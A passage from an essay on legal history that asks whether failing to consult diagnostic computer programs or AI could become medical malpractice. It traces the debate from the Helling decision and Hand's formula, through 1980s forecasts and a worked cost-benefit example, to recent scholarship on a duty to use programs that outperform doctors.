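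The justices expressly declined to use *Helling* because the court had not yet decided it when the doctors gave their advice. This is hard to reconcile with *Gates*, where the court applied the *Helling* rule even though most of the care came before that decision. The choice made no difference to the Harbesons, because the trial judge had found the doctors' conduct imprudent as well as below average. *Harbeson* supports the claim that an ordinary careful doctor looks up what he or she does not know, but not the claim that a court may demand more than ordinary doctors do.

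### Why most courts kept to custom

Few courts outside Washington followed *Helling*. California's Supreme Court also replaced a medical standard with one of reasonable prudence, in a similarly narrow class of cases. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision on informed consent, the court said that prevailing medical practice is evidence of the proper standard but "does not itself define the standard". Elsewhere, judges mostly went on asking what other doctors did. Hand's rule had limited success even outside medicine. Hemel reports that Landes and Posner found that later courts citing *The T.J. Hooper* had generally not rejected custom as completely as Hand did.

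Courts usually deferred to medical custom, partly because judges and jurors did not trust themselves to set medical standards. To decide whether a healthy 25-year-old needs an eye-pressure test for glaucoma, a jury has to know how common the disease is, how often the test is wrong, and what happens to people who get a false alarm. Custom is easier to prove, and it gives doctors fair notice of their legal duty. Physicians and lawyers who criticised *Helling* defended custom as the fairer and more reliable standard.

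Hindsight was another difficulty, because the court saw only the patient whom the missing test would have helped. Supporters of Hand's formula thought it would correct for this, because it requires estimating the risk as it stood before anyone was hurt. Forst, who in 1974 proposed replacing the traditional standards with such calculations, also thought doctors ordered needless tests because the law was too vague for them to know when they were safe from liability.

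Others predicted that calculation would make doctors more defensive. They feared that courts would define risks and benefits too narrowly, for example by ignoring what a doctor learns from trying a treatment and watching the effect. The legal scholar Tribe warned that people who use mathematics in court tend to favour whatever is easiest to count. In the *Helling* calculation, that would be the price of the test. But the answer depends on the value of a young woman's sight, which the formula cannot determine.

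Judging doctors by custom also caused problems, because doctors often disagreed. Courts had to protect anyone who followed a "respectable minority" of the profession, and more than one judge complained that malpractice should not be decided "by a plebiscite". Courts could start from custom and still criticise it by asking what a "reasonable and prudent" doctor would do.

*The Decision-Analytic Approach* calls the principle behind *Helling* "unassailable" but warns that it might encourage doctors to use diagnostic technology indiscriminately. That would be a misuse of Hand's formula, which can also weigh against using a test. The article gives the example of electronic fetal monitoring, where the costs of routine use might turn out to exceed the benefits.

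## Could failing to use a diagnostic program become malpractice?

If the young woman's doctor did not use the diagnostic program on a busy night and her appendix burst, her lawyer would have to argue that a careful doctor would have consulted it, even though almost no doctors did. From the 1970s onward, lawyers predicted that courts would one day accept this argument, but none of them could cite a case about a diagnostic program.

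### The forecasts

Petras and Scarpelli had already connected Hand's tugboat case with doctors in a 1975 article, *Computers, Medical Malpractice, and the Ghost of The T.J. Hooper*. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a law review issue on computers, Bigelow (1977) asked whether anyone had a duty to use them. He reported that no court had explicitly recognized such a duty, though writers had suggested one for high-risk work such as commercial aviation and the space program.

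Bigelow's own examples came from business. In 1976 a New York court held that a payee should have used modern technology to verify an old and visibly altered cheque before accepting it. Bigelow also imagined a company whose accounts were years behind while all its competitors kept theirs current by computer, and thought its directors could be liable. Both are easier cases than the doctor's, because the cheque was obviously suspect and the directors had fallen behind their industry's custom, whereas a doctor who ignored diagnostic programs in 1977 was following custom.

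Bigelow also warned against relying blindly on computers. A gas company's computer issued a notice to cut off a customer's supply whenever its records showed an overdue bill, and a court held that the company had to have a person review the notice before shutting off the gas.

Watson's 1981 symposium paper was titled *Liability for Failure to Acquire or Use Computers in Medicine*, and Kibble-Smith and Hafner later cited it alongside *The T.J. Hooper*. Norris and Szabo, also writing in 1981, were more cautious. They expected the medical profession to raise its own standards as computers became common, and courts to step in only if the profession was too slow. Reliable, cheap systems for diagnosis and treatment did not yet exist, so they thought the chance of liability for not using one was "relatively remote".

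They also expected economic pressure to spread computers before legal pressure did. Hospitals needed to cut costs and would adopt computers to save skilled labour, so clinical use would probably become widespread during the 1980s. This was wrong for diagnosis, partly because the programs only advised doctors. A hospital that installed one still had to pay a doctor to examine the patient and make the decision. Even programs that might have saved doctors some time spread slowly. According to *Computers for Decision Making* (1984), interest in programs that took a patient's history had peaked in the late 1970s, but few had moved from research into practice.

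Averill's 1984 article likewise forecast a duty to consult the machines only once they were ready for clinical use. The Computer/Law Journal printed it under "Comments", where American law journals usually put students' work, so it carried little authority beyond its reasoning. Kibble-Smith and Hafner were more confident in 1986, but they wrote mainly about searching the medical literature.

By 1989 the prediction had broadened to information systems in general. As computers spread through medicine, the argument went, a doctor who did not use them might be violating professional custom, and failing to use even an uncommon technology could bring liability if it was available and reduced the patient's risk. This argument treats very different kinds of software as one category. Many doctors stored and retrieved information by computer in 1989, but that custom could not prove that careful doctors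 used a program to help diagnose a patient with a tender abdomen.

### Searching the literature

In the 1960s, a doctor who wanted a computer search of the medical literature mailed a form to the National Library of Medicine and often waited three to six weeks. MEDLINE, the library's online service, cut the wait to minutes when it became available nationwide in 1971. By 1986, according to Kibble-Smith and Hafner, it held more than five million citations and handled more than two million searches a year. Most doctors left searches to medical librarians because the commands were hard to learn, but new software such as PaperChase let them type searches in ordinary language on a personal computer.

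Kibble-Smith and Hafner described an Atlanta internist who was about to see a teenage boy with a numb chin. A thirty-second search found one article, on nineteen patients whose only symptom was numbness on both sides of the chin, nine of whom had malignant tumours. A scan then showed a fast-growing lymphoma behind the boy's eye that a routine examination would have missed, and chemotherapy began two days later.

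They thought a court might find a specialist "not reasonably prudent" for failing to make or request such a search when something in the case called for one. *Harbeson* gave them some support, since the doctors there had looked nothing up after a patient asked about a drug's risks. In *Burton v. Brooklyn Doctors Hospital* (New York, 1982), a man who had been blind since his premature birth won a suit over the oxygen-rich air that doctors had given him. The treatment was conventional at the time, but custom did not protect the defendants because they had better information: they were themselves researching the dangers of excess oxygen, which included blindness. *Burton* does not establish a duty to search, however, because these doctors already knew of the danger.

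An overlooked article also makes good evidence because it has a date and a fixed text. Kibble-Smith and Hafner thought a patient could have the article admitted despite the hearsay rule by offering it to prove that the doctor's research was careless, not that the treatment was wrong. If nobody consulted a program, there is no such evidence, and the young woman's lawyer would have to run the program afterwards on the findings in her chart. The defence would object that whoever entered the findings knew how the case had ended.

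Some of the other comparisons were weaker. In *Mahr v. G.D. Searle* (1979), an Illinois court treated journal articles about a contraceptive pill's side effects as notice to its manufacturer, and Kibble-Smith and Hafner suggested considering the same idea for doctors. But a manufacturer has to follow the literature only on its own products, while a general practitioner would have to follow it on nearly everything. Kibble-Smith and Hafner also pointed out that lawyers must check whether the decisions they cite are still good law, but a lawyer doing this knows which decision to look up.

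A doctor making a diagnosis often does not know what to look up. A search answers a question the doctor already has, such as what Dilantin does to an unborn child or why a boy's chin is numb. The young woman has a common symptom, and her doctor has a common explanation for it. A diagnostic program might help her by listing appendicitis even if the doctor never thought of it. But a doctor who hasn't thought of it would see no reason in her case to consult the program. A duty to use the program would therefore have to cover every patient with sudden abdominal pain, which is much harder to justify than a duty to look up a drug when a patient asks about it.

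### What a court would have needed

A court that wanted to follow Hand or *Helling* would have needed evidence that the program was available to the doctor, that tests had shown it helped patients, and that using it cost little compared with the benefit. The patient would also have had to show that using it would have prevented the injury.

Other medical devices have met these conditions, some quickly. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes how courts came to expect X-rays. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used them only "as a matter of extreme care", and held that omitting one did not entitle the patient to a directed verdict. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to establish a case of negligence. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders in 1988, about ten years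 after the first clinical reports, when a working group of the American Heart Association endorsed them after studies showed that they improved survival.

Failing to use most diagnostic programs of the 1980s could not have been malpractice, because the programs were not generally available to doctors. Levinson and Dambro (1984), in *Medical Applications of Computers*, introduced doctors to MYCIN and the Pittsburgh program CADUCEUS, but getting to use such a program was much harder than reading about it. MYCIN was by then a demonstration, and PUFF served one hospital's laboratory. Mortimer acknowledged in 1989 that many expert systems were still in development. Doctors in the eight hospitals of the English trial did have the Leeds program, so a court could at least have found that it was available to them.

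The Leeds program also had the best evidence of benefit, but much of that benefit had come from its printed form, which made doctors ask every question. A plaintiff would therefore have had a stronger case over a doctor's failure to use the form than over failure to use the program. The form cost almost nothing, needed no computer, and was closer than any program to the cheap, harmless eye test in *Helling*.

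Computing costs were falling. Levinson and Dambro wrote of inexpensive microcomputers and cheaper mainframes, although Kibble-Smith and Hafner still considered database connection time expensive. The doctor's own time was a greater obstacle, as experience with MYCIN had shown.

Causation would have been hard to prove even if a program was available and cheap. The young woman would have had to show that the program would have listed appendicitis prominently, that the doctor would then have kept her in hospital, and that surgeons would have operated before the appendix burst.

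### A $50 consultation

Suppose, with invented figures, that each consultation with a program costs $50, mostly in the doctor's time. One consultation in 500 reveals a serious illness that the doctor would have missed, and finding it is worth $100,000. The expected benefit is therefore $100,000 / 500 = $200 per consultation, four times the cost. By Hand's formula, a doctor who does not consult the program is negligent.

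But the program also suggests diseases that patients do not have, and a doctor who takes those suggestions seriously has to rule them out. If half of all consultations produce a false lead that costs $300 to investigate, the average consultation costs $150 more. This raises the burden to $200, which cancels the gain. Half is a fair assumption, given how many irrelevant diagnoses the commercial programs suggested when Berner and colleagues tested them.

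The estimated benefit may also be too high. A correct suggestion from the program helps the patient only if the doctor accepts it, and if doctors dismiss half of the correct suggestions, the expected benefit falls to $100. A full calculation would also subtract the harm to patients whose doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after reading the program's list.

Doctors could improve the balance by using the program selectively. Suppose 50 of the 500 patients puzzle their doctors, and four in five of the missed illnesses occur among those 50. The table again uses the original assumption that the doctor acts on every correct suggestion.

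| | All 500 patients | The 50 puzzling patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at $200 a consultation | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Missed illnesses found, on average | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value of finding them | $100,000 | $80,000 |

For the puzzling patients, consulting the program is worth eight times what it costs. Even if every one of those consultations produced a false lead, the total cost would be only $17,500. A court could therefore reasonably have limited the duty to difficult cases, much as Kibble-Smith and Hafner limited the duty to search to cases that called for it. That limited duty would not have helped the young woman, because her doctor was not puzzled.

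### Objections to a duty

Kibble-Smith and Hafner thought that courts might come to expect computer searches, but they also made a good argument against liability based on access to information. They cited an English study that counted 47,900 facts and 29,900 concepts that medical students had to learn in their first two years of basic science, or about 24 new items an hour. Computers could make this overload worse. If a doctor faces an enormous range of possibilities, it is hard to say that any particular choice was unreasonable, and a doctor who is aware of an article may not know how to apply it.

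A good diagnostic program would reduce this burden by narrowing the possibilities. Information overload is therefore an objection to requiring bad programs, such as one that returns a long list of mostly irrelevant diseases.

A duty to use computers would also have been hardest on poorer hospitals. In *Rogers v. Okin* (1979), a federal court considered claims against doctors at Boston State Hospital, a public hospital that could not match private salaries and struggled to keep competent staff. The court took the hospital's resources into account and did not hold the doctors responsible for the difference between its treatment and that of private hospitals. Kibble-Smith and Hafner expected such reasoning to protect hospitals without computers only temporarily, because much equipment that doctors now consider basic once seemed too expensive to require.

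The reasoning in *Rogers* protects a doctor better than it protects a hospital. A doctor on night duty cannot consult a program that the hospital never bought. The hospital would have to explain why it spent the money on something else, and it might have a good reason. If it was short of nurses, for example, another nurse could easily have prevented more harm than a computer.

Doctors might also consult a program only to protect themselves. Kibble-Smith and Hafner feared that the costs of "defensive research" would be added to those of defensive medicine. Running a diagnostic program would cost less than following up on its results. Once a list of diseases was in the patient's file, a doctor afraid of being sued would want to rule out every one of them, and many of the $300 false leads would be pursued for that reason.

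Courts can also require a device too early and then find it hard to drop the requirement. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve both deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies cast doubt on this, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts, and Froomkin and colleagues report that some doctors blame the legal system for adopting such technologies before anyone has proved that they help. A court that had required diagnostic programs because of their scores on written cases would have risked the same mistake.

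### Can a doctor have to consult a program but not obey it?

A duty to consult a program does not imply a duty to follow it. Doctors must order certain tests but may discount results that do not fit the patient. Bigelow's gas company could use its computer as long as a person reviewed its output.

A doctor's freedom to disagree with the program makes the duty to consult it harder to enforce, because a doctor who never ran it can argue that its answer would have made no difference. The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Bolitho*. A doctor who had failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his windpipe. The judges asked whether that decision would have been negligent, concluded that it would not, and rejected the lawsuit. By the same reasoning, if a responsible doctor could have overridden the program's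 diagnosis of appendicitis, the young woman would lose her case even if the failure to consult the program was careless.

In the GPT-4 trial, access to a more accurate model barely raised physicians' scores. If physicians behave the same way with patients, a duty to consult a program would prevent few injuries. A duty to follow its advice would prevent more, but the program would then no longer be merely advisory.

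Froomkin and colleagues argue that once a program is demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law will require its use. At first the standard might be a doctor and a program together, since they make different mistakes. But if the program later does as well alone, a hospital could meet the standard without the doctor, and a doctor who overrode the program would take "a terrible malpractice risk". US regulators have already allowed a program to work alone in one narrow field, screening for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration permitted the sale of IDx-DR, which gives its decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

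Froomkin and colleagues want to change malpractice law to make a doctor's meaningful participation part of the standard of care, so that programs don't take over diagnosis completely. They worry that if programs make nearly all the diagnoses, and later programs learn from those diagnoses, an error could persist unnoticed, and fewer doctors would train in the specialties needed to catch it.

They admit that keeping the doctors would be expensive. It could also harm some patients for the sake of keeping future programs accurate, because a doctor who is allowed to override a better program will sometimes do so wrongly. Having doctors diagnose a sample of cases independently, without controlling the treatment, might provide much of the same check at less risk.

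### The law today

No English or American court appears to have held a doctor negligent for failing to consult a diagnostic program. In an October 2026 review of the field, Sánchez wrote that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) similarly reports that doctors in the European Union are in principle free to choose their methods and that no medical standard for using AI has yet developed there.

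Courts' deference to custom is only part of the reason. Froomkin and colleagues cite a 2009 count in which almost half of American states judged doctors by reasonable care rather than by what most doctors do. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose legal summaries courts often follow, approved a restatement of malpractice law. It measures doctors by the care that their profession regards as competent, which may differ from the care most doctors give. Under that standard, an expert could testify that competent doctors regard a diagnostic program as necessary even though many hospitals have not bought one, but the expert would still need evidence that the program helps patients.

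Legislators could also create a duty without waiting for a court. After Robert Guthrie developed a cheap and reliable test for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, American states required hospitals to screen newborns for it.

Writers have since repeated the 1980s forecast for newer technology. *Electronic health records* predicted in 2015 that doctors who kept paper files would have to explain in court why they had not switched, especially if an electronic record could have prevented the mistake. In 2019 Froomkin and colleagues thought the law would treat machine diagnosis as the standard of care soon after programs became statistically superior to doctors. Language models now diagnose written cases far better than physicians do, but courts have not yet imposed a duty to use diagnostic programs.

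Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law, failing to use a program should not count as negligence on the basis of the program's accuracy alone. The paper covers programs that analyse data such as medical images, but not language models. Berz argues partly that a program may outperform the average doctor without outperforming the doctor being sued. This is a weak reason for a general rule, because English law holds every doctor to the standard of an ordinary skilled one, and the least able doctors would gain most from a good program. The argument is more persuasive about causation, since an excellent doctor's patient might have fared no better with the program.

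Berz's point about averages is stronger when applied to patients. A program can be more accurate overall and still be worse for a minority whom its data represent poorly. The young woman belongs to such a group because the Leeds program could not diagnose an ovarian cyst. A good score across all patients with abdominal pain would partly reflect the program's success with men.

Berz also argues that Hand's formula cannot settle whether a doctor was negligent if nobody can estimate the risk of using an opaque program on a particular patient. But doctors prescribe drugs based on results from large groups, often without knowing why a drug works in one patient and fails in another. Berz answers that drug regulation assures doctors of safety and effectiveness in a way that the approval of AI products does not. If so, better trials could remove the obstacle, since it is the quality of the evidence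 and not the use of statistics.

Berz thinks doctors could have a duty to use a diagnostic program once it had been approved by a regulator and endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, and once doctors had enough information about its purpose, data and limits. Regulatory approval alone would permit doctors to use the program but not require them to. Even then, a hospital has many compliance steps to complete before its doctors can start. The NHS has identified 29 for introducing AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary.

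If NICE endorsed a program for sudden abdominal pain on these terms, Berz would expect the young woman's doctor to use it or explain why not. The doctor could answer that the program was unavailable that night, that the patient had refused it after a proper explanation, or that it was not designed for patients like her, but a general distrust of computers would not be enough.
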